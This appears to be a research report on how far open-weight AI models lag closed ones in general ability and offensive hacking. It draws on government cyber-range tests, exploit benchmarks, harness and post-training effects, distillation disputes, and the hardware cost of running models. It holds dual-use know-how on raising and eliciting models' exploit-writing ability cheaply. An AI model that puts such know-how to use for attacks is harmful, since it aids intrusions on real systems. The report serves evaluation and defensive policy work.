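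Epoch AI has estimated the gap in both general ability and hacking. It measures general ability with an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. In October 2025, Epoch AI calculated that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of three months, or about 7 points on the index, since January 2023. For January to May 2026, it found an average gap of four months, or 8 points, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

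The four-month figure comes from a rule that favors open-weight models. For each day, Epoch AI takes the best open-weight model available and finds the latest date when the closed frontier was not significantly better. It recalculates the index many times from random resamples of the results, and the open-weight model counts as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. If Epoch simply required the open-weight model to have a higher score, the lag would be six months. The longer figure also fits the size of the gap better. Epoch found that the frontier had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before they answer) appeared. At that rate, closing the 8-point gap would take almost seven months.

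For hacking, Epoch AI built a separate index from about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test how well a model writes exploits. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimates that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, matches the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the same result as a comparison between "today's best open-weight model" and closed models from six to seven months ago, which suggests that Epoch counted back from October. GLM-5.3 was older than that, since Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, wrote about it on 21 August. If Epoch did count from October, the model's lag at release was probably about five months or less, close to the other estimates for hacking.

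yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, applies the lag formula to a general index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4, which was 3.4 months older. Among the 23 open-weight models that set a new open-weight record on that index, the lag ranged from 2.2 months to 9.8.

### Results since October 2026

AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026) is the newest test of hacking ability. AISI ran both models on three new ranges with stronger security measures than its earlier ones. Mythos 5 came out in June 2026 and represents the closed frontier at that time, although Anthropic has since built more capable models. Kimi's weights were published in November, about five months after Mythos 5 came out.

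*Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi completed an attack on a small corporate network called Doing Life in three of ten attempts, and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once, while Mythos 5 came close but never finished. With so few attempts, these differences mean very little, and "comparable" is the right word for the two models. Neither completed the hardest range, Zero Energy, but two newer closed models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, did. None of the ranges had human defenders.

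This largely settles the question AISI left open in July. Open-weight models did repeat the spring jump, and took about as long as before. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, had reached a similar conclusion about GLM-5.3 in September, five months after their employer, Anthropic, announced Mythos Preview.

### Why the figures differ

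| Open-weight model | Estimate | What the tests cover | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | Lyptus | Length of hacking tasks | 5.7 |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Short hacking tasks | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Long simulated attacks | 7 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Hacking benchmarks | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | General ability | 6 |
| GLM-5.2 | yaroslavvb | General ability | 3.4 |
| GLM-5.3 | Barry | Hacking, mostly exploits | 6 to 7, probably counted from October |
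| Kimi K3.1 Pro | AISI | Long simulated attacks | About 5 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Raschka | General ability | 2 |

Estimates of the lag for GLM-5.2 alone range from 3.4 months to almost seven, partly because the mix of tasks differs. Kimi K3.1 Pro was two months behind in general ability but about five months behind in simulated attacks, so anyone who used a general index to judge the danger from hacking would have expected it too early. But CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier in hacking than overall. Open-weight models also trail by about seven months on an Epoch AI test that involves reasoning about photographs of IKEA furniture.

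The measured gap also depends on which tests an index includes. Some benchmarks are now so easy that the best models all score near the maximum. On one set of competition mathematics problems in the CAISI assessment, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6 percent, Mythos Preview 99.5 and GPT-5.5 100, so an index with many such tests would show almost no gap. Very hard tests can't separate weak models, which all score near zero. The index yaroslavvb uses relies on tests that are hard for today's models, and it ranks Solar Mini, a small model from early 2024, above several stronger models. yaroslavvb had to exclude Solar Mini by hand. Cloutier and colleagues argue against using one set of benchmarks for every period, because each benchmark is "a product of a particular era".

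The formula also exaggerates small differences in score. Closed models improve in steps, so T can only fall on a release date. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 came out 73 days apart. An open-weight model that just matches Opus 4.6 on some test is four months behind, but a slightly lower score could add more than two months to its lag. The difference between AISI's four months and Lyptus's 5.7 may therefore reflect only a small difference in score.

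Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune more aggressively for public benchmarks. CAISI's results fit this. On a public set of real software bugs, GLM-5.2 scored 75 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 81. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test in which models rewrite programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 42 and GPT-5.5 scored 78. Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.2, placed it between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding, while CAISI found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. This doesn't prove tuning, since PortBench may demand something that GLM-5.2 is bad at, but it suggests that public benchmarks understate how far open-weight models lag.

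Scores also depend on how much effort and computation testers put in. When CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai recommends for mathematics problems, scores on those tests were 5 to 10 percent higher. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports higher success rates on The Last Ones than Axios does, with six of ten for Mythos and three of ten for GPT-5.5, and adds that performance was still improving when the runs reached their limit of 100 million tokens. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* describes a hacking competition whose organisers sought more effort by inviting outside teams to enter their own AI agents against people. The best agent finished in the top 10 percent of more than 8,000 human teams. People who download weights can keep improving their prompts and software for as long as they like, so an open-weight model's score at release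 is best read as a minimum.

All these estimates compare open-weight models with closed models that companies have released or at least let outsiders test. Raschka and Epoch AI both point out that companies may have stronger models in private. If a company had a capability for three months before releasing it, the technical gap is three months longer than the measured lag. Those extra months matter less for defenders, because they cannot prepare with a model they cannot use. A limited release gives only some defenders time to prepare. Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, who could start looking for flaws months before a comparable open-weight model appeared. Everyone else had to wait for them to find and fix the flaws.

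The lag is also a poor guide to when a particular attacker will gain the capability. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), an economic model of the decision to release weights, distinguishes three periods: the lag between release dates, the time an attacker needs to get an adequate substitute "through any channel", and the time until an actual attack. An attacker doesn't have to wait for the open-weight model if they can get a closed one to help, but may have to wait much longer if they lack suitable hardware.

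Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. People often quote this figure in the debate over open-weight models, but it measures the gap between countries rather than the gap between open and closed models. Although most leading open-weight models are Chinese, the estimate also includes closed Chinese models and leaves out American open-weight ones.

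### How a short lag can go with a large difference

In July, GLM-5.2 was only about four months behind closed models on CAISI's hacking benchmarks, but the gap in capability was large. On ExploitBench, which gives partial credit for each stage of building an exploit, GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent, compared with 41 percent for GPT-5.5 and 57 percent for Mythos Preview. Both of those models had appeared in April, two months before GLM-5.2. The lag was short because GLM-5.2 had caught up with February's models, but the best closed models improved a lot between February and April. Epoch AI estimates that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking.

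Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, is a more extreme case. At release, it was 95 days behind on Raschka's general index. Yet NIST, the US standards agency that includes CAISI, reports that K3 built no exploits that took full control of the target in 41 ExploitBench tasks, while the best closed models averaged 20 such exploits.

The size of the difference depends on how quickly the frontier is moving. AISI tracks the length of hacking task that the best models can finish with 80 percent reliability. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and Mythos and GPT-5.5 then beat even that trend. If the lag is L months and the doubling time is d months, the best closed model can handle tasks that are

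2^(L/d)

times as long as the best open-weight model can. With a lag of five months and a doubling time of eight, the ratio is about 1.5. With the same lag and a doubling time of 4.7 months, it is about 2.1. So the open-weight models could fall further behind in ability without the lag changing by a day.

General ability is also improving faster. On Epoch's index, the best closed model scored about 159 in April 2026. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November. That is a rise of 15 points in under seven months, which would have taken about a year on the earlier trend. These figures are approximate because Epoch's scores shift a little when it recalculates the index. A four-month lag amounts to about 5 points at the old pace and about 9 at the new one.

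### Whether the lag is shrinking

In hacking, the lag shrank between 2025 and the middle of 2026 and has been roughly steady since. AISI's estimate fell from a range of six to ten months to one of four to seven. Its December result of about five months falls within the newer range, and AISI concludes that the gap "has broadly held". Epoch's October estimate of six to seven months probably doesn't indicate an increase once the counting date is taken into account. Most of the evidence for the earlier narrowing comes from one institute, and each estimate depends on one or two models, so a change of a month either way would be hard to detect.

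The lag in general ability shows no clear trend. Epoch's average rose from three months to four, a small change between periods of very different lengths. yaroslavvb finds that the lag peaked at almost ten months in December 2024 and then fell to between two and three and a half. Raschka's figures vary from release to release: 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when it came out on 1 December 2026. The smallest lag matters most for the spread of capability, since an attacker can download whichever model is best.

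In hacking, open-weight models trail closed ones by fewer months than they did in 2025, but rough numbers suggest that the gap in ability hasn't narrowed, because both have been improving faster. The midpoint of AISI's range for the lag in 2025 is eight months. The length of tasks that the best closed models could handle was doubling every eight months, so they could handle tasks twice as long as the best open-weight models could. The midpoint for July 2026 is 5.5 months, and with a doubling time of 4.7 months the ratio is about 2.3. Defenders with access to the best closed models may therefore have kept their advantage over attackers who use open-weight ones, but they have less time to use it before the attackers' tools improve. For most of 2025, an organisation that takes six months to fix its systems could finish within the lag, but now it often can't.

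Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which Martin quotes, expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models in 2027. One way to test this forecast is to see when an open-weight model beats the Zero Energy range. GPT-6 Astra, one of the two models that have beaten it, was out by 23 October 2026. If the lag stays between four and seven months, an open-weight model should do the same by about May 2027.

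## How capability passes into open and smaller models

Open-weight developers catch up with closed ones partly by reusing what others have worked out. As training methods improve, smaller models can also reach the same level of ability as earlier, larger ones, and they run on cheaper hardware. Some small models can already recognise serious flaws when a tester shows them the code that contains them, but there is much less evidence that they can find such flaws on their own.

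### Published methods and cheaper training

A company that makes an advance can rarely keep it secret for long. Cloutier and colleagues describe a cycle in which one lab pulls ahead and the others work out what it did and copy it. OpenAI released o1-preview, the first reasoning model, in September 2024. By the middle of that year, every major lab was already publishing research on the same idea, so rivals knew roughly what to build. An updated version of DeepSeek's R1 closed the gap on a set of reasoning benchmarks 8.5 months after o1-preview's release.

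Open-weight developers also publish their methods. The paper *GLM-5* (2026) describes how Z.ai trained a base model on 27 trillion tokens, with an early emphasis on code and reasoning. Z.ai then increased the amount of text the model could handle at once from 4,000 tokens to 200,000, and followed this with several rounds of reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attempts). A competitor still needs its own data and computing power, but it can skip many experiments that Z.ai had to run.

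Better methods also reduce the cost of reaching a given result. Researchers usually estimate the computation needed for training as

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) and D is the number of tokens in the training text. If a better method reaches the same ability with half the parameters and the same text, training takes half the computation. Cloutier and colleagues give the example of Qwen2.5-72B, which came close to GPT-4o with about a sixth as many parameters as Llama 3.1 405B. The saving is often smaller than this suggests, because developers tend to train small models on more text.

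### Distillation and the dispute over it

In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model a large number of prompts, records the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The developer can do this through one or many customer accounts, without access to the stronger model's weights. Companies often distil their own large models into cheaper ones, but distilling a competitor's model without permission is disputed.

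On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models since late 2024. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026) lists them as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai developed the open-weight models that have come closest to the frontier in hacking tests.

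China rejected the accusation the next day, shortly before planned talks, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). The state-run Global Times article *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) quotes a Commerce Ministry spokesperson, who called the claims groundless, described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms. The technique is common, but that doesn't settle whether these companies used it on American models without permission.

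The accusation also doesn't establish how much distillation helped. Anthropic separately attributed campaigns against its Claude models to seven China-based labs. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that none of these disclosures measures distillation's role in Chinese AI as a whole.

A White House memorandum of 23 April 2026 argued that models distilled this way only appear to match the originals, on selected benchmarks. *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026) disputes this with a private test of ten hacking scenarios. The scenarios use flaws that Lebovic's team had found but not made public, including one that allowed account takeovers at a major American bank, so developers could not have tuned their models to them. Z.ai's GLM-5.1, allegedly distilled from Claude Opus 4.6, did better than Opus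 4.6 on the test. Imitation alone would be unlikely to produce that result, so probably either the allegation is wrong or Z.ai's other training added a good deal.

Distillation also depends on access to a model's outputs. Competitors had little chance to copy Mythos Preview's outputs while only selected defenders could use it, yet open-weight models caught up with it about as quickly as they had with earlier models. This suggests that distillation isn't essential for catching up, but the evidence is weak because competitors may have been able to query GPT-5.5, which was nearly as good at hacking.

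### Further training of an existing model

Developers first train a base model on huge amounts of text. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions and complete tasks. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, two months after GLM-5.2. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, states that the two share a base model and that "every gain comes from post-training".

*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, explains how Z.ai trained the model. Z.ai had it attempt tasks in simulated workspaces and rewarded it for succeeding. In one task, set in a machine learning engineer's working environment, the model had to find out why a training program was slow, speed it up and prove that the output had not got worse. Z.ai needed more workspaces than its staff could build, so it had AI agents build them. A separate AI grader checked that each task was solvable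 and scored the attempts. Z.ai trusted a grader only if it accepted a correct solution and rejected an unfinished one.

Z.ai deliberately included hacking in its model's training. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company had the model practise finding vulnerabilities in controlled environments. Hacking suits this kind of training because software can often check the result, for example by detecting whether a program crashes. The model card calls the resulting ability "emergent", which is only partly right because Z.ai meant to improve the model at finding flaws. However, the model's ability to exploit them grew more than the company had expected, and its score on ExploitBench more than doubled.

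A group that could never afford to train a base model with 753 billion parameters, the size of GLM-5.3, can download a public one and train it on hacking tasks. It still needs the tasks, the graders and enough computing power to train a model that large, so this is realistic for a company or a state but not for most hobbyists.

### Better harnesses

A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools and memory and lets it make repeated attempts. Without one, a model can answer questions about code but can't reliably run code, open files or remember what it has already tried. Aspen Digital's *Beyond model restrictions* quotes Andy Gill, who compares choosing a good model and ignoring the harness to "buying a race engine and fitting it to a shopping trolley".

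*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) cites a project called AgentFlow to show how much the harness affects a model's performance. With the same model in different harnesses, success on 89 command-line tasks ranged from 20 to 80 percent. AgentFlow also automatically revised a harness for an open-weight model and used it to find ten previously unknown flaws in a web browser in real use, all of which the browser's maker confirmed. The search took 192 graphics processors a week, or about 32,000 processor-hours, which would cost roughly $65,000 at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour.

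Riegler and colleagues' own experiment used a tiny model with 1.2 billion parameters and a program with nine planted weaknesses. Their pipeline searched the code for suspicious patterns, supplied a hand-written collection of attacks and checked whether the program crashed. The full system found all nine weaknesses. When the researchers removed the hand-made parts, the model caused no confirmed crashes and cited the right line of code for only two weaknesses, so nearly all the capability had come from the people who built the pipeline.

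A capable open-weight model gets more out of a harness. In APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026), the security engineer Niels Provos describes a harness that found new flaws in widely used software with several models, among them the open-weight GLM-5.1. Provos also used the harness to replicate one of Mythos Preview's best-known finds, a flaw that had been in the OpenBSD operating system since 1998. (Provos had added the faulty code himself.)

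A better harness can therefore raise the ability of a model that people downloaded months earlier. It can also help closed models, so it doesn't necessarily narrow the gap between them and open-weight ones.

### The rule for shrinking models

Suppose a certain level of ability takes N0 parameters today, and the number needed halves every d months. After t months, the number needed is

N(t) = N0 × 2^(−t/d)

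*Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known estimate of d. It defines a model's density as the number of parameters a reference model would need to get the same scores, divided by the number the model actually has. A two-billion-parameter model that scores the same as a six-billion-parameter reference model has a density of three.

To build the reference scale, the researchers trained a series of small models, the largest with about 0.8 billion parameters, and measured how prediction errors fell as size increased. They then used larger open-weight models to relate prediction errors to benchmark scores. Across 29 open-weight models, the highest density available doubled about every 3.3 months. The version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* covers 51 models released up to April 2025 and gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua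 University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*. Doubling the density halves the parameters needed for a given score, so d is also about 3.5 months.

For an ability that takes 400 billion parameters today, the number needed a year later is

400 billion × 2^(−12/3.5) ≈ 37 billion

The answer depends heavily on the halving time, d. If d were seven months, a model with the same ability would still need about 122 billion parameters after a year, too many for a gaming graphics card.

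The rule describes new models that developers train with better methods. It doesn't mean that anyone can compress a large model into a small file. Xiao and colleagues found that existing compression methods, including distillation, usually produced smaller models with lower density than the originals.

### Why attack tasks may not follow the rule

Xiao and colleagues used five benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, logic puzzles, mathematics and short programs. They warn that a different choice of benchmarks would change the rate. None of the five requires a model to follow a plan through dozens of steps on a network, which is where GLM-5.2 stalled in the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attack. Xiao and colleagues also measured base models, before post-training, and GLM-5.3 shows how much hacking ability post-training can add. Hacking ability could therefore reach small models faster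 or more slowly than the general rule suggests.

Smaller models are also limited by how many facts they can store. A better-trained model can reason well with fewer parameters, but it still has to store arbitrary facts, such as the year a club was founded, because it can't work them out. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested this with 1,400 factual questions and found that, across 100 open-weight models, newer ones recalled hardly any more facts than older ones of the same size. Attackers often need obscure facts about old software. A model with internet access can look some of them up, but it first has to identify what to search for.

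Larger models may not be better at every security task. *Condensing Law of Security Information* (Tan, Cui and colleagues, 2026) argues that medium-sized models are best at spotting attacks, though it doesn't cover carrying them out.

Lebovic's ten scenarios include the most direct comparison of small and large models at hacking. Qwen 3.6, which has 35 billion parameters, did better than its predecessor Qwen 3.5, which has 397 billion. It also regularly beat Opus 4.6 in some scenarios, although Lebovic does not consider it a general replacement for Opus. Under the rule, shrinking a model to an eleventh of its size takes about a year, but these two models are only one generation apart. The large Qwen 3.5 had scored well on public benchmarks and then did badly on this test, so the improvement probably came more from a change in training than from a steady trend. Ten scenarios from one company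 are also too few to estimate a halving time for hacking.

The evidence is better for general ability. In 2025 Epoch AI found that a single top gaming graphics card, costing under $2,500, could run models that matched the best models of six to 12 months earlier. It cautioned that developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks, so the real lag may be longer. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* lists the four measures behind the finding, and none of them is a hacking test.

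Ahmad Osman, a conference speaker, predicted that one gaming card with 32 gigabytes of memory will run a model as good as GLM-5.2 by late 2027, about 18 months after his forecast (AI Engineer, 2026). Such a card can hold a compressed model of roughly 50 billion parameters. Under the rule, it would take about 14 months for a model of that size to match GLM-5.2, which has 753 billion parameters, so Osman's forecast implies slightly slower progress.

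### Recognising a flaw and finding one

Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* describes tests that critics have often cited as evidence that small models can do what Mythos Preview did. The security company AISLE took a function from the FreeBSD operating system in which Mythos Preview had found a serious flaw, and showed it to eight cheap or open-weight models. All eight spotted the flaw, including the smallest, which uses only 3.6 billion of its 20 billion parameters at a time and costs $0.11 per million tokens.

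Model size was a poor predictor of success. The models' results differed on the subtler OpenBSD flaw, which only GPT-OSS-120b fully worked out. Qwen3 32B called the OpenBSD code "robust", though it had assessed the FreeBSD flaw correctly.

But AISLE had already done much of the search by picking out the right function from an entire operating system and explaining where the function's data came from. A commenter on *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compared the models' task to telling a needle from a single straw instead of finding it in a haystack. Fort acknowledges that the tests do not show open-weight models finding and exploiting the flaw from start to finish.

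False alarms make the difference clearer. AISLE later gave six of the models the repaired function, three times each, and they wrongly reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs. Only GPT-OSS-120b was right every time. At that error rate, a model checking a program with 10,000 functions, ten of them flawed, would raise about 6,660 false alarms even if it caught all ten. The true rate would probably be lower, since a recently repaired function is unusually easy to mistake for a faulty one, but somebody would still have to check the reports.

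Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, express the cost of each confirmed flaw as

cost per confirmed flaw = (G + V) / (n × p)

where G is the cost of generating n reports, V is the cost of checking them and p is the share that are real. A cheap model reduces G but can raise V. If each check in the example took ten minutes, checking would take about 1,100 hours. A harness that automatically tries to crash the program can do much of this work.

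Even a confirmed flaw isn't a working exploit, and a working exploit can be worth far more than it costs to have a model read some code. Pesoli and colleagues cite a broker that offered $5 million to $7 million in 2024 for ways to break into iPhones.

AISLE's full system does find flaws in whole programs. In a comment on the essay *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, Fort wrote that the system had found six new flaws in curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, where Mythos had found one. Fort treats this as separate from the small-model tests. The system uses a range of models and a lot of built-in expertise, so its success supports the case for harnesses, which AISLE sells, more than for small models.

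Lebovic's test is better evidence that a small model can work unaided, because a perfect score required it to find and exploit the flaw by itself. *Finding Zero-Days with Any Model*, the version of the article on Provos's site, reports that a smaller distilled Qwen model could not run the workflow at all, so Provos ran it with GLM-5.1 on Z.ai's servers. Small models can find and exploit some flaws in limited targets, but searching a large program still seems to require a large model, an elaborate harness or both.

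### What it costs to run these models

The cheapest way to start using an open-weight model is to pay a company that hosts one. Z.ai charges $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens for GLM-5.3, and its subscriptions start at $18 a month. Almost anyone can afford that, but the host can see the requests and close the account.

The UK AI Security Institute calculated the cost of its tests at the developers' list prices. A simulated attack of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 on short tasks that both models always solved. Actual bills may differ because the institute ran the open-weight models through other hosts.

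Using a cheaper model doesn't always save money. An attacker could run DeepSeek V4-Pro 71 times for the price of one run with Opus, but the extra runs won't help much if the model keeps getting stuck at the same step. Provos found that GLM-5.1 cost about as much per investigation as Anthropic's mid-priced Claude Sonnet because it used more tokens.

Running a model privately requires enough memory to hold all its parameters, even if it uses only some of them for each token. The 35-billion-parameter Qwen model takes about 18 gigabytes when compressed to four bits per parameter, a common form of compression that can reduce quality. At that size it fits on a gaming graphics card that many hobbyists already own, and Lebovic notes that a compressed version runs on a laptop.

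A determined individual or a small criminal group could afford the hardware to run GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller relative of GLM-5.3. The Flash model has 320 billion parameters and takes about 160 gigabytes. jyn (2026) estimates in *we have a year to fix security everywhere* that suitable hardware costs $5,000 to $15,000. In one test, an Nvidia machine costing roughly $6,000 produced about 20 tokens a second. A Mac with 256 gigabytes of memory starts at about $9,500.

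Speed is a bigger limit, because a home machine running at 20 tokens a second writes only about 1.7 million tokens a day. The 100 million tokens in a simulated attack cost $85, or less than a dollar per million, while input to Opus 4.6 normally costs $5 per million. Most of those tokens must therefore be earlier text that the model rereads at a discount. But if even five million of them were new text, the home machine would need about three days to write them.

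The full GLM-5.3 needs about 377 gigabytes of memory at four bits per parameter. Two linked 256-gigabyte Macs, which cost about $19,000 together, would in principle be enough, but running many attacks at once would require data-centre hardware. Companies, states and well-funded criminal groups can buy or rent that hardware, and only they could realistically run a search on the scale of AgentFlow's.

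## What open-weight models can do in attack tests

In tests, the best open-weight models have written exploits that take control of browser software and broken into simulated small-company networks that nobody was defending. On most of these tests, they fail more often than they succeed. Security specialists prepared every test, so the results are better evidence of what a model can do for an expert than for a beginner.

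### What each benchmark measures

Benchmarks test different stages of an attack, so a model can do very well on one and badly on another. Someone who can make a program crash has found a flaw but may be unable to exploit it. Taking control of the program is much harder, and an attacker who does so still controls only one program on one machine.

CyberGym gives a model a program's code and a description of a known flaw, then tests whether the model can produce input that triggers the flaw and crashes the program. Z.ai reported scores of 84.5 percent for its GLM-5.3 and 83.8 percent for Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to Baptista and Chen of Reuters in August 2026. But few crashes reveal new flaws. *GLM-5.3*, an article by the Italian technology firm noze, cites the paper that introduced CyberGym, in which manual checks of 759 crashes confirmed nine new flaws, or about one for every 84 crashes.

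ExploitBench tests what a model can do with a flaw it has been given. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built it from 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs code from web pages. The model submits attack code, and a grading tool runs the code and checks what it achieves. Results fall into five tiers. At the bottom, the code only reaches the flaw or crashes V8. Further up, it can read and change memory that should be off limits. At the top, it controls which instruction V8 carries out next or makes V8 run any code the attacker chooses. The last of these, called arbitrary code execution, earns the full 16 points for a task.

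An ExploitBench percentage is therefore an average of partial credit, so a model can score 30 percent without ever taking over V8. Z.ai reported scores of 54.4 percent for GLM-5.3 and 78 percent for Mythos 5. The two did equally well at causing crashes, but Mythos 5 was much better at exploiting flaws.

Researchers need a simulated network with several machines to test a whole break-in. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) point out in *AGENTCYBERRANGE* that few such networks are open to outside researchers, and that existing public benchmarks mostly test isolated skills. Outsiders can rerun ExploitBench, but they mostly have to trust a government institute or a company for results on whole attacks.

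### Kimi K3

The UK and US institutes tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 together in July 2026, days before the company was due to publish the weights. K3 scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, with no points for arbitrary code execution, and GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). CAISI had put GLM-5.2 at 21 percent two weeks earlier, so a gap of a few points between models means little.

K3 did better on The Last Ones, a simulated company network with a 32-step attack path. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, though with so few attempts its true success rate could be anywhere from under 1 percent to about 45 percent. Only four publicly released closed models had completed the attack before, and the best of them did so in six or seven attempts out of ten.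 The institutes concluded that K3 can attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" by itself if someone first gets it into the network and tells it to attack.

The institutes had switched off the American models' deployment safeguards to measure their full ability. An ordinary customer would have got less help with an attack from those models, so the scores exaggerate K3's disadvantage for a criminal.

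Irregular, a company that tests AI models on offensive security, ran K3 on its own machines. Its report, *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, describes strong results on single technical tasks, including forging certificates and exploiting a browser. The report lists K3 at 2.8 trillion parameters. At four bits per parameter, the model needs about 1.4 terabytes of memory, nearly four times as much as GLM-5.3, so few people outside companies and governments could run it privately.

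### GLM-5.3 and exploit writing

GLM-5.3 appeared a few weeks after K3 and was much better at writing exploits. In an assessment published on 17 September 2026, CAISI called it "the most cyber-capable open-weight" model, as quoted by Fasano and colleagues. CAISI scored it at about 9.8 out of 16 points on ExploitBench, or 61 percent, and had scored Mythos Preview at 57 percent in July. For GLM-5.3, CAISI took the best of three attempts at each task, which raises the average, so the two scores are comparable only if it counted attempts the same way for Mythos Preview.

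Japan's AI Safety Institute repeated the test with one attempt per task and nearly reached the opposite conclusion. According to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), a Japanese news report, GLM-5.3 at first averaged only 0.61 points out of 16, compared with 2.80 for its predecessor, GLM-5.2. The institute's staff read the logs and found that on 32 of the 41 tasks the model had never sent code to the grading tool. They changed three settings in the harness, which mostly concerned whether the model could see its earlier reasoning as it worked, and the average rose to 8.34 points, or 52 percent. The institute doesn't know which of the three changes mattered most.

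With the new settings, GLM-5.3 reached the top tier on eight tasks and achieved arbitrary code execution on seven of them. GLM-5.2 never reached the top tier, and Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.8 reached it once. The comparison with Opus may be unfair because the institute used its score from an earlier round instead of retesting it. Running GLM-5.3 on all 41 tasks took 74 hours and cost about $679, or roughly $85 per top-tier result.

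The institute had reported on 2 October, four weeks before it published the new results, that advanced exploit writing had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent. That conclusion was reasonable for GLM-5.2, but Z.ai had already released GLM-5.3 when the October report came out.

The institute warns against reading too much into the top-tier results. It ran V8 outside the browser. In Chrome, V8 runs inside a sandbox, a barrier that keeps a hijacked part of the program away from the rest of the computer, so an attacker would need another exploit to get out. The flaws were also already public, so GLM-5.3 may have learned from published explanations of them during training. But a poor result doesn't prove that a model lacks an ability, because people who download it can change its tools and instructions, and such changes can improve results, as in the jump from 0.61 to 8.34.

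### Anthropic's comparison with Mythos Preview

On 29 September, Anthropic published its own analysis of GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3*, a blog article from the hosting company Donweb, reports that the model built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. If both models had 410 attempts, their success rates were 12 and 14 percent, and chance alone could easily explain the difference.

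An attacker can also try more than once. If every attempt had an independent probability p of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a model has a 12 percent chance of success on each attempt and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts is about 72 percent. The real chance for a particular flaw could be much higher or lower, because a model tends to succeed repeatedly on easy flaws and never on hard ones.

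The most surprising result came from the cheaper GLM-5.3 Flash, which put together a reliable attack on Chrome for $20.40 at Z.ai's prices, according to an automated French summary of Anthropic's findings (Le Fil IA, 2026). Antipov (2026), in *Китайцы выложили в открытый доступ карманную фабрику цифрового оружия*, also puts the cost at about $20 and describes the attack as a complex chain of exploits. This covers the computation but not the researchers' time. Still, a determined individual could afford the hardware to run Flash, so at least some of this ability is no longer confined to data centres.

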